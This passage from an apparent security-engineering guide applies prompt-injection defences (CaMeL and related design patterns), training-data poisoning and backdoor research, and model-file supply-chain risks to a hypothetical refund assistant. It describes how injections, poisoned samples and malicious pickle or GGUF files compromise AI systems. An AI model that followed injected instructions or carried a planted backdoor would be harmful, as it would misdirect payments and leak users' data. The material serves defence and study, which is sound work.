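Human approval works only if people have time to think. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Suppose the company pays about 40 refunds a day, averaging 30 euros. Staff who must approve all 40 will soon click without reading, but they may look properly if they see only the six above 50 euros. The approval screen should show the order and delivery records rather than a summary written by the model, which could contain the attacker's version of events.

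The designer must also plan for the model failing without an obvious error. NCSC tells teams to consider what would happen if the error rate suddenly rose and how they would notice, since the model cannot report the rise itself. For the refund assistant, a simple counter outside the model could suspend automatic refunds when hourly approvals reach three times the usual number.

### Designs that hold when the model is fooled

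These measures reduce risk, but a designer can go further and assume that the attacker already controls the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

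| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Cause the wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about its own document |
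| Dual LLM | One language model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the untrusted data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

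The last column shows why Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. Planning in advance also does not protect against a malicious request from the user, and the refund assistant's users are the people most likely to attack it.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the best-known attempt to build such a design for agents with varied tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It combines the dual-LLM pattern with tags that record where each piece of data came from, an older idea from computer security.

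*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why both parts are necessary. An agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. A privileged model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts Bob's address and sends him the time. A separate interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a quarantined model, which reads the messages but has no tools and can only return a value.

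Suppose an attacker posts an instruction for the agent to forward all the company's files. The quarantined model may try to follow it but has no way to forward anything, and the privileged model never receives the instruction, so the planned sequence of actions doesn't change. But if the attacker instead posted a false address for Bob, the program would run as written and send the message to the wrong person.

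The tags deal with this second attack. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and a value computed from others inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call. A policy that forbids sending to an address from an untrusted source would block the message. Nikolaou and colleagues include a similar rule that the agent must never send money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. Their own system, CaMeLoT, catches bad plans by checking many such rules against the program before it runs.

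### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings, including banking and the messaging service Slack. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched off and on. With policies on, it blocked the attack in all 588 completed runs that they scored for security, but it finished far fewer of the ordinary tasks. The Slack results in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) show a similar drop in completed tasks.

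| Tasks | Model | Finished without policies | Finished with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Banking, Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Slack, *Language-Based Agent Control* | GPT 5.4 | 17 of 21 | 5 of 21 |
| Slack, *Language-Based Agent Control* | Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 | 6 of 21 |

In the whole-benchmark comparison in *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system finished 59 and let a few attacks through. An agent that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate is hard to interpret alone, a point *MetaPermit* (2026) also makes.

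The lost tasks have two causes, and better models seem to help with only one of them. The first is that the privileged model must plan before it sees any data, so it cannot add a step when a result is unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, on industrial maintenance tasks with no policies in force, CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The second cause is the policies, which forbid some of the things users ask for. The Slack results suggest that this loss remains even with strong models.

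Much of CaMeL's protection comes from the planning. Garby and colleagues count 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack in the banking test as needing a tool call that would never appear in a legitimate plan. Even with policies off, only a few attacks succeeded against CaMeL. A company whose system handles payments would still want the policies, because the remaining attacks exploit calls that the plan does contain.

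CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that its tags can miss information revealed by something *not* happening. If a program changes a variable only when a bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, yet CaMeL leaves it untagged. Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when agents work together. They asked a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as harmless data. The third received it as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack of this kind in their tests.

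Agents that click through ordinary programs are harder to protect. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still steer the agent down an unwanted branch of its own plan, for example with an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice. Policies offer little help because a click has no fixed meaning to check. The refund company therefore has good reason to give software a narrow refund function instead of letting an agent operate the staff website.

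The most relevant limit for the refund assistant arises when the untrusted text is itself the request to pay. Tracking where data came from does not show whether such a request is honest. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, which let only two of 1,296 attacks through. In both, the user had asked it to read a file and pay as the file directed, and the attacker had replaced the file. They report that one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation was of the same kind, which CaMeL's designers consider outside its scope.

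### The refund assistant redesigned

Every customer email is a payment request from an untrusted source, so adding CaMeL to the existing assistant would not be enough. A strict policy would block nearly every refund, because the choice of order depends on the email. A looser one would let the email decide. But the company handles the same few kinds of request every day, and its own developers can write the plan once, in ordinary code:

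1. A program matches the sender's address to an account and lists that account's recent orders.
2. The model reads the email without access to any tools. It returns one order number from the list and one of six reason codes, with no free text.
3. The program rejects any other answer and passes the email to staff.
4. For a valid answer, the program sends a fixed reply with a link to the company's website. The customer logs in, selects the order and requests the refund there.
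5. The refund service, which never receives the email or the model's answer, checks the company's records. It pays only if the warehouse has scanned the returned goods or the courier has recorded the parcel as lost.
6. The service takes the amount and the payee from the original payment. The 100-euro ceiling and the 2,000-euro daily limit still apply, and all other claims go to staff.

Even if an injected email controls the model completely, the model can give only 30 valid answers, one for each combination of five recent orders and six reason codes. The worst result is a reply with an unhelpful link. A tester can replace the model with a script that tries all 30 answers and confirm that no money moves. This holds however clever the email is, but it depends on the login page and the refund service, which need the same care as any other payment software.

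Requirement 2 in the traceability table must also change. It allowed the assistant's account to look up an order and refund it. Under the new design, the model has no account in the refund system, and the refund service has its own account.

The redesign makes the assistant less useful and its replies stiffer. Suppose warehouse or courier records support 24 of the company's 40 refunds a day. The other 16 depend on the customer's word, usually that something arrived broken. Staff spend five minutes on each of these, or 80 minutes a day, and a claim made on Friday evening may wait until Monday. Customers who used to get their money by sending one email now have to log in, and some will complain.

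The company could recover some of this by paying claims for broken items worth up to 15 euros without evidence, once a year per account. Customers would claim through a form on the website, so an injected email still could not trigger a payment. A fraud group with 300 accounts could take 4,500 euros a year. If the change spared staff 40 minutes a day at 30 euros an hour, it would save about 5,000 euros over 250 working days. The saving is close to the possible loss, so the decision is not easy. It also has little to do with AI, because a customer can lie about a broken item without any injection.

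### Explaining decisions and publishing details

Explainability is probably the most disputed of the trade-offs that ENISA names. People can correct only what they understand. ETSI recommends designing systems so that the people responsible for outputs can easily assess them, and a customer who knows why the company refused a refund can point out a mistake. However, attackers can also learn from explanations. If the original assistant told customers which sentence had led to its decision, a fraud group could reuse that sentence in many more emails.

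The conflict is greatest when a decision depends on wording. In the redesigned system, the company might explain that the warehouse has not yet received the parcel, which lets honest customers know what to do without giving dishonest ones anything to copy. The company can explain payment decisions fully while keeping the details of its fraud checks for staff.

Publishing technical details raises a similar problem. NCSC accepts that sharing designs and research helps the whole field, but warns that attackers usually begin by gathering information and that details of a model's architecture and training data help them. The refund company gains little by advertising its base model, so it could leave the name out of its marketing. But it should not rely on keeping the name secret, because former employees will know it and attackers may guess it. ETSI's rule on telling users about poorly documented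 models may also require the company to disclose it.

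## Requirements for training data

The redesigned refund assistant can no longer pay anyone, but the tickets still determine how it sorts emails, and strangers wrote most of them. Under requirement 6 in the traceability table, every ticket must have a recorded source and collection date. Booth and colleagues ask for more in practice PW.3, which covers all data used to train, fine-tune or test a model. Of its three tasks, analysing the data for poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before use has high priority. Tracking provenance and adding examples of attacks to the training and test data have medium priority.

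### The developer's procedure

A developer can do most of this work in eight steps.

1. Register each source. The entry names an owner and says how the company obtained the data, who can write to the source and what the model should learn from it. The refund company has two sources: the support mailbox, with 38,800 tickets, and the old support system, with 1,200.
2. Record each item's address and retrieval date. For a web page, these are the URL and the time of download. For a ticket, they are the ticket number, the sender's account, the time it arrived and the time of export.
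3. Freeze a snapshot. The developer exports the tickets to a read-only copy, and the training program reads that copy and never the live mailbox.
4. Hash the snapshot. The developer computes one hash for each ticket and one for the whole list, and stores them where nobody who can edit the tickets can change them.
5. Check format and anomalies. A script rejects broken or duplicate tickets and hidden characters. It then lists accounts that sent sudden bursts of email, and phrases that nearly always come with the same outcome.
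6. Quarantine doubtful records in a folder that the training program cannot read. They stay out unless two people agree to readmit them. If the script wrongly flags 2% of the tickets, staff have 800 to read, which takes about 13 hours at a minute each.
7. Control who may label or edit. Two named employees assign the reason codes, the system records the author and old value of every change, and a third person approves any change to more than 50 tickets at once.
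8. Log whatever has no known provenance. Here that means the 1,200 tickets without collection dates, which are in the dataset only under a waiver.

Steps 5 to 7 alter the dataset, so the developer freezes and hashes the finished version used for training, as well as the version originally received.

The first two steps follow ETSI. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends recording at least the source and the date and time, so that a developer who hears of a poisoning attack can tell whether the affected data is in their dataset. Anyone can write to the support address, so the company has the same reason to keep these records for support tickets, even though they are not public data in the usual sense. ETSI also requires developers to repeat their data checks when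 they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, which for the refund assistant means every month.

Suppose a tester writes 500 attack emails containing injected instructions and labels each with the correct reason code, so that the model learns to ignore the instructions. An anomaly script can't distinguish these emails from poisoned data, and anyone who can edit them could poison the model while appearing to defend it. The attack emails should have their own entry in the register, and none of them should come from the emails reserved for the release test.

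### What each check catches and misses

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Source register | Data from a place that nobody approved | Text planted in an approved source, such as the mailbox |
| Address and date | Records from a source that someone later reports as poisoned | Poison that nobody reports; senders with false details |
| Snapshot and hashes | Any change after the export | Anything planted before it |
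| Format check | Broken files, duplicates, hidden characters | Well-formed sentences |
| Anomaly script | Large or clumsy groups of planted records | Small groups in ordinary wording |
| Human reading | Single tickets with an absurd request or a wrong label | A pattern across many tickets that each look fair |
| Label control | One person secretly changing outcomes | A planted email that deserves its label |

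Better software improves the fifth row only up to a point. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for image-text training data. When one attack had poisoned 20% of the examples, the filter removed 20.07% of the data, including every poisoned example, and the attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 4%. On other mixtures, it could miss small poisoned sets or discard a lot of clean data to find them.

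### How few planted records are enough

Even a small set of poisoned documents is a serious problem because it may be enough to create a backdoor. The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. Some of the smaller models received half or double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. In these documents, a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. They then gave each model ordinary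 passages with and without the trigger and measured how unpredictable its continuations became.

Training on 250 poisoned documents installed the backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 documents were not enough. The number needed did not rise with model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The test for success was an increase of 50 in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the output is, and the models' increase exceeded 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

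A second set of experiments is closer to the refund company's situation, because the company only fine-tunes. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples to answer in German whenever a trigger appeared. In all three, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 planted examples. The number depended much more on the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights, than on dataset size. On the smallest dataset, the attack needed 90 planted examples at the lowest learning rate and only 20 at the highest.

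Souly and colleagues chose these simple behaviours partly because they are easy to measure. They did not determine whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data, or whether backdoors from early training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Why a percentage is the wrong unit

A team might write, "At least 99.9% of training tickets shall be clean." With 40,000 tickets, this rule allows 40 planted ones, just below the range that worked in attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo. It allows 50 with 50,000 tickets and 90 with 90,000, so the requirement loosens as the dataset grows, while the attacker's task stays about the same. A 99% rule would allow 400 planted tickets in the original 40,000.

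The rule is also hard to test, because a random sample can miss rare planted tickets as easily as rare faults. If 50 of the 40,000 tickets are planted, a reviewer would have to read about 2,300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer would still have to recognise it as planted and find the other 49.

Percentages are still useful for general data quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that models became worse at predicting clean text as the poisoned share of their training data grew, with the loss following an approximate power law in that share. A company could therefore set a percentage limit for mislabelled or garbled tickets and use counts for deliberate poisoning.

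A development team can count how much training data each outsider contributes, even if it has not found the poisoned examples. A requirement can therefore set a limit, such as "No customer account shall contribute more than five tickets to a training dataset." To test this, a tester adds a sixth ticket from one account, which the pipeline must reject. An attacker would need ten accounts to plant 50 tickets. The limit would deter a dishonest customer with one account, but a fraud group with 300 accounts could still plant 1,500 tickets. Counting accounts that share a delivery address or payment card as one would make the limit harder to evade.

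### Later experiments agree on counts but not on the number

Experiments published in 2026 mostly support counting planted examples rather than measuring their share of the data, but they show that 50 or 250 is not a universal threshold. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to add an unauthorised action to its normal work, varying the numbers of planted and clean examples separately. Success again depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share. Fewer than 750 never worked, even when they made up almost half the data.

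In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on data that included planted documents, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The documents were meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it saw a trigger. With 2,500 planted documents, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of test prompts. The exact figure is unreliable because it comes from a single training run, but the effect is far weaker than the one Souly and colleagues achieved with a tenth as many documents and a simpler behaviour.

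Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to training data can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, 5,000 planted examples had no effect alone, but they produced the planted behaviour in 72% of triggered responses once the team added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. Longer training did not explain the difference.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Planted records |
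|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 worked; 100 did not |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers in German | 50 to 90 |
| Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuning | Answers in German, learned from lists of numbers | About 500 among 100,000 clean |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | An unauthorised action | None below 750; common from about 1,000 |
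| Hu and colleagues, training from scratch | Running an attacker's command | 2,500 had a very weak effect |

The behaviour planted in the assistant would be to choose a particular reason code when a certain phrase appears. This seems closer to switching language than to running a command, so the company should probably plan for the low end of the table. The 1,200 undated tickets are more than enough for any fine-tuning attack listed, which is a good reason not to renew their waiver.

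Clarke and colleagues explain their result with a simple model. In the planted examples, the trigger always appears together with the task, so training cannot separate their effects and mostly attributes the behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The share of the behaviour that the model picks up is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

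where *p* is the number of planted examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 planted examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The formula does not explain why a large enough planted set sometimes works alone, and Clarke and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis.

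This affects step 6 for the refund company. A developer who is unsure about a quarantined batch might fine-tune a test model on it alone, see nothing wrong and readmit the batch. It could still create a backdoor when mixed with ordinary tickets, so the test has to use the full mixture.

### Data written by a model

Suppose a developer wants to add 5,000 complaints written by a language model to the training data, to cover problems that customers rarely report. Because no outsider wrote them, attackers have one less way to poison the data. But the language model may have unwanted traits, and reading the complaints may not reveal those traits.

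Cloud and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats, and the student sometimes showed a preference for cats too. A reviewer could read every line of such a dataset and find nothing to remove.

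In their German experiment, Clarke and colleagues added a trigger to the same method. The teacher, instructed to answer only in German, wrote number lists for requests from a user called Michael. The team kept only lists of whole numbers, so the data contained no German words. After training on these lists and the clean ones, the student answered in German when a prompt mentioned Michael and in English otherwise.

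According to Clarke and colleagues, Cloud's team found that subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of extra weights instead of the whole model. Clarke and colleagues found that it also occurred when they trained all the weights, although it later disappeared in most of those runs. Changing the optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, removed the effect from the German experiment. Hidden influence can also occur without a teacher. In another of their experiments, a model trained on outdated bird names from an 1838 book began to answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. Clean examples strengthened that effect too.

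The refund company could meet the same-weights condition without noticing. Each month it fine-tunes the same base model and adds the log of the previous month's answers to the training data. If the developer uses those answers as labels, the previous month's assistant becomes the teacher of the next one. An order number and a reason code probably carry less hidden information than a long list of numbers, but the new assistant would also learn the old one's ordinary mistakes. It is safer for staff to assign the labels without seeing the assistant's answers.

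For invented complaints, the register should list the generating model's name and version, its full instructions and the date. It should also tag each complaint as model-written, but the tag should be kept out of the text that the assistant learns from, because it could act as a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such source-specific features before mixing datasets, though they have not tested this. Choosing a generator built on a different base model should also reduce the subliminal risk, but it would not reduce errors that a reader could see.

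Some teams also use a model to rewrite their training data, but this can leave planted claims in place. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that rewriting removed unnatural strings but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims written as normal prose.

### Trace, remove and retrain

Record-keeping may not stop an attacker from planting text in the training data. The attacker chooses the trigger, and a filter cannot search for a phrase the developer does not know. Hu and colleagues add that when a few planted documents are enough for an attack to work, a filter has to find nearly all of them. They also found that planted text stating a rule in ordinary prose worked better than imitation conversations, which are easier to spot.

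The usual reply is that provenance helps once the phrase is known. Suppose that in February an employee notices that the model assigns the lost-parcel reason code to every email containing "kind regards from the lighthouse". The refund service still checks the courier's records, so it pays nothing. The developer searches the snapshot and finds the phrase in 60 tickets from 12 accounts. The register shows that those accounts sent 55 other tickets before the company introduced its limit of five. The developer removes all 115, since the others may contain a second phrase, and fine-tunes again from the original base model, because starting from February's weights could preserve what the model learned from those tickets.

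The company needs a model to run until the new one is ready. Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. The company can use the snapshots to find a safe version. If the first of the 60 tickets arrived in November, the January model may have the same backdoor, so the company has to return to a model trained before November or send emails to staff in the meantime.

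Provenance helps a company repair a model faster once someone notices a problem, but it does little to reveal the problem. A backdoor that the attacker uses twice a year could easily stay hidden, so the company still depends on monitoring and on testers who search the trained model for backdoors.

Tracing and retraining depend on records that a company may not have kept. Booth and colleagues give provenance only medium priority and suggest that teams consider storing old training data. A team that plans to trace and retrain needs to treat both as requirements. Old tickets also contain personal details that the company may have to delete. It could delete the text and keep the ticket's number, dates and hash, along with a coded account number if the law allows. With the account number, a developer could still remove every ticket from a suspect account, but could no longer search the deleted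 text for a phrase.

Removing part of the poison may or may not be enough. Cutting 60 planted tickets to 20 could leave too few for the attack to work, but removing 90% of 5,000 would still leave 500, about as many as Clarke and colleagues needed. Souly, Pallakonda, Hu, Clarke and their colleagues all knew where the poison was because they had planted it, so their experiments do not show how well a team could trace it from records.

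The company can use a drill to measure how well a developer can find and remove poisoned training data. A tester plants 60 tickets containing a trigger phrase, from 12 invented accounts, in a copy of the dataset, fine-tunes a test model on it and gives the developer only the phrase. The developer has two working days to find the tickets, remove them and produce a model that no longer reacts to the phrase. The retrained model then has to go through validation like any other change.

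### The base model's data

None of these records cover the base model, which another organisation trained, probably on text from the web. Attackers have had practical ways to tamper with such text for years. Graf and colleagues credit earlier work by Carlini and colleagues with showing two of them. An attacker could buy web addresses listed in a published dataset that does not store copies of the pages, or edit widely used sources such as Wikipedia. If the dataset's publisher had released hashes, they would expose the first attack, because the downloaded page would no longer match. They would not expose a change made to a Wikipedia page before the publisher copied it.

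Graf and colleagues studied a less selective method, posting comments on ordinary websites. They simulated it on stored copies of web pages to avoid disturbing real sites. They detected comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting. By comparison, an attacker might need only 50 emails to poison the refund assistant's tickets.

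It is unclear how much of this poison would survive until the company receives the model. Souly and colleagues greatly weakened their German backdoor with corrective fine-tuning, in one case using only 50 to 100 examples, but those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, so a company could not write them without knowing what that behaviour was. Hu and colleagues put their models through three further stages of clean training. When about 0.1% of the original text was planted and the trigger was an ordinary file path, for 92.7% of test prompts the largest model still ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

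The two studies that compared model sizes also found opposite trends. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger as model size increased from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less of it after fine-tuning, from about 40% of the effect at 65 million parameters to under 15% at 709 million. The studies tested different behaviours and used different training methods, and all these models are small by current standards, so neither trend can be safely extrapolated to frontier models.

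If the refund company learns that its base model contains a backdoor, it cannot fix the problem by removing tickets from its own data, and it cannot afford to retrain the base model from scratch. It has to switch to another base model and fine-tune that one on the same snapshot. The register should therefore list the base model as a source, with its publisher, version, download date and whatever the publisher has disclosed about the model's training data. The company should also have an alternative base model in mind in advance.

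## Requirements for environments, code and model files

The source register records which base model the refund company uses, but a developer still has to download, load and fine-tune that model with third-party software. An attacker who gets into the training machine could replace the dataset, the weights and the logs together, without needing to poison any tickets.

### Separate environments

An environment is a group of machines and accounts that serve one purpose. Booth and colleagues give high priority to Task PO.5.1, which is to separate and protect each environment. The refund company could use four environments.

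| Environment | Holds | Who may use it | Cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Code and invented tickets | Developers and coding agents | Real tickets, weights, payments |
| Training | Ticket snapshot, base model, fine-tuned weights | The training program; developers, who start jobs and read the logs | The internet, payments |
| Test | Candidate model, release test emails, dummy payment account | Testers | Real payments, training data |
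| Production | Approved model, live emails, refund service | The deployment service and staff on call | Development and training, apart from a monthly export of logged emails |

Least privilege applies to programs as well as people. The training program's account can only read the ticket snapshot and write new weights to one folder. This limit is at least as important for the program as for an employee, because the program will run whatever code its libraries contain.

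The environments should enforce these limits without relying on their users' knowledge of security. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), notes that data scientists and machine-learning engineers know much less about security, on average, than conventional software developers.

One requirement could be that no program in the training environment shall be able to connect to anything outside it, except the company's own package store. A tester runs a training job that tries to reach ten addresses, including the refund service and a public website. All ten attempts must fail and raise an alert.

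Separation can make debugging harder, because some faults appear only with real emails and a developer who has only invented tickets may struggle to reproduce them. The company could allow supervised debugging sessions inside the training environment, which is slower but keeps the real tickets there.

### Secrets and the model registry

A secret is a password, key or token that lets its holder act as a particular account. Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring every environment continuously for secrets in plain text. Secrets also end up in notebooks, training logs and recorded conversations with models, so checking only the code is not enough. LiteLLM (2026), whose Python library passes an application's requests to different language-model providers, found in March that one of its logging features could record API keys in plain text.

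The refund company could test its scanner by planting 20 fake keys, five each in code, a notebook, a training log and a logged model reply. The scanner must report all 20 within ten minutes.

The company also needs a rule that after a leak, it will revoke every exposed credential before issuing any new ones. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua, which makes the security scanner Trivy, explaining that after an earlier break-in it replaced its credentials over several days instead of revoking them all at once. An attacker with one valid token could have used it to steal the replacements, and on 19 March attackers compromised Trivy itself.

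The model registry stores every version of the model and marks the one in service. Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring it continuously for changes. For the refund assistant, the registry should raise an alert when anyone adds a version by hand, replaces an existing file or changes which version is live. It should send its log to a separate account, because an intruder who can alter the registry will probably try to erase the evidence. A tester uploads a model from a developer's account, waits for the alert and then tries to delete the log entry.

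### Access to the weights

With indirect access to the weights, people send inputs to a running model or submit jobs that use it, but never handle the weight file. Model extraction is still possible, but every query is logged. Booth and colleagues also recommend keeping weights and settings apart from training data, so that one stolen password does not expose both.

They add that a model trained on personal details may need the same access restrictions as the data. The refund company lets two named developers read the fine-tuned weights directly, so both should already have permission to read the tickets.

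Some training methods use a reward model, a second model that scores the main model's outputs, and train the main model to produce outputs that score well. Booth and colleagues recommend storing reward models separately from other models and data. Someone who could edit the reward model would change what the main model learns without touching its training data, and someone who could copy it could search privately for bad outputs that score well. The refund assistant has no reward model because it learns from labelled tickets.

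Multi-party authorisation requires at least two people to approve an action. Booth and colleagues list it among measures to use in proportion to risk, along with encryption and machines that have no network connection. The refund company needs it for replacing the live weights, because otherwise one dishonest or careless employee could deploy an untested model to customers. Reading the weights doesn't need this control, since the base model is public. A laboratory with valuable unreleased weights should also require two people to approve copying them.

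### How a model file can run code

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a small program, which an interpreter inside Python runs to rebuild the saved object when someone loads the file. The program can import and call almost any Python function, including functions that run operating-system commands. Loading a malicious file can therefore let an attacker take over the computer.

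Pickle files are still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 model repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. About 45% contained a pickle file, and 21% provided models only in that format.

Safetensors is a safer format that stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading a file does not run instructions from it. Booth and colleagues only suggest considering such formats and give the task low priority. That seems too weak for a company that downloads its base model, since choosing Safetensors takes almost no effort when the publisher offers it.

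PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, instead has a restricted loader that reads pickle files but allows only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would reject. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes malicious files that got past the restriction, and its most effective attack evaded scanners 63% of the time.

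Safetensors does not cover the other files that come with a model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found that 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) included custom code that can run during loading if the user agrees to trust it. Model scanners mostly do not check this code because they look at the model files. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a malicious "model" from November that had no weights and drew no warning from the hub.

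Another risk is the chat template, a short script that arranges the system prompt and the user's message into the model's input. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models, downloaded 2,428 times in total, in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. One attacker hid a program after the end of the weights, which loading software does not read. After publishing the model, the attacker changed the template so that the model's output instructed users to run a command that unpacked the program. Safetensors blocks the hidden program because its loader rejects files with extra data at the end, but it does not block malicious templates. A developer who had checked an early version of the model could still have downloaded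 a dangerous one later.

### What scanners miss

In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) loaded 77,974 Hugging Face model files while recording how each one interacted with the computer. They found 23 malicious files, or about one in 3,400. They also compared their tool, RE-MOAT, with five others on 275 harmless and 59 malicious files.

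| Tool | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| PickleBall | 26.5% | 0% |
| Fickling | 42.5% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 42.5% | 0% |
| RE-MOAT | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are limited evidence of how well the scanners work, because most of the malicious files had been public for some time and scanner makers could have updated their rules. RE-MOAT's score also depends on what counts as malicious. It missed 26.2% under the labels that earlier researchers used, because it ignores files that run code without affecting the computer.

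False alarms are a practical problem when malicious files are so rare. If ModelScan's error rates held for all 77,974 files, it would flag about 9,900 harmless files and 21 of the 23 malicious ones. A developer who found one real threat in every 470 alarms would soon stop investigating them.

New attacks are even harder to catch. Digregorio and colleagues describe a flaw from early 2025 in Keras, another machine-learning library, that allowed a file in a supposedly safe format to run code even in the library's safe mode. Some of the hub's scanners still missed the flaw weeks after it was disclosed.

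The refund company should therefore scan every download but rely mainly on what it agrees to load:

1. Download only from the publisher's own account, and copy the account name from the publisher's website. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a malicious copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads, a figure that the attackers had probably inflated.
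2. Record the exact version and its hash, and never fetch "the latest".
3. Accept weights only in Safetensors. If the publisher offers only pickle, convert the file on a disposable machine that has no network connection and no secrets.
4. Refuse custom code unless two developers have read it and copied it into the company's own repository.
5. Store the chat template with the system prompt, so that the same approval rule covers both.

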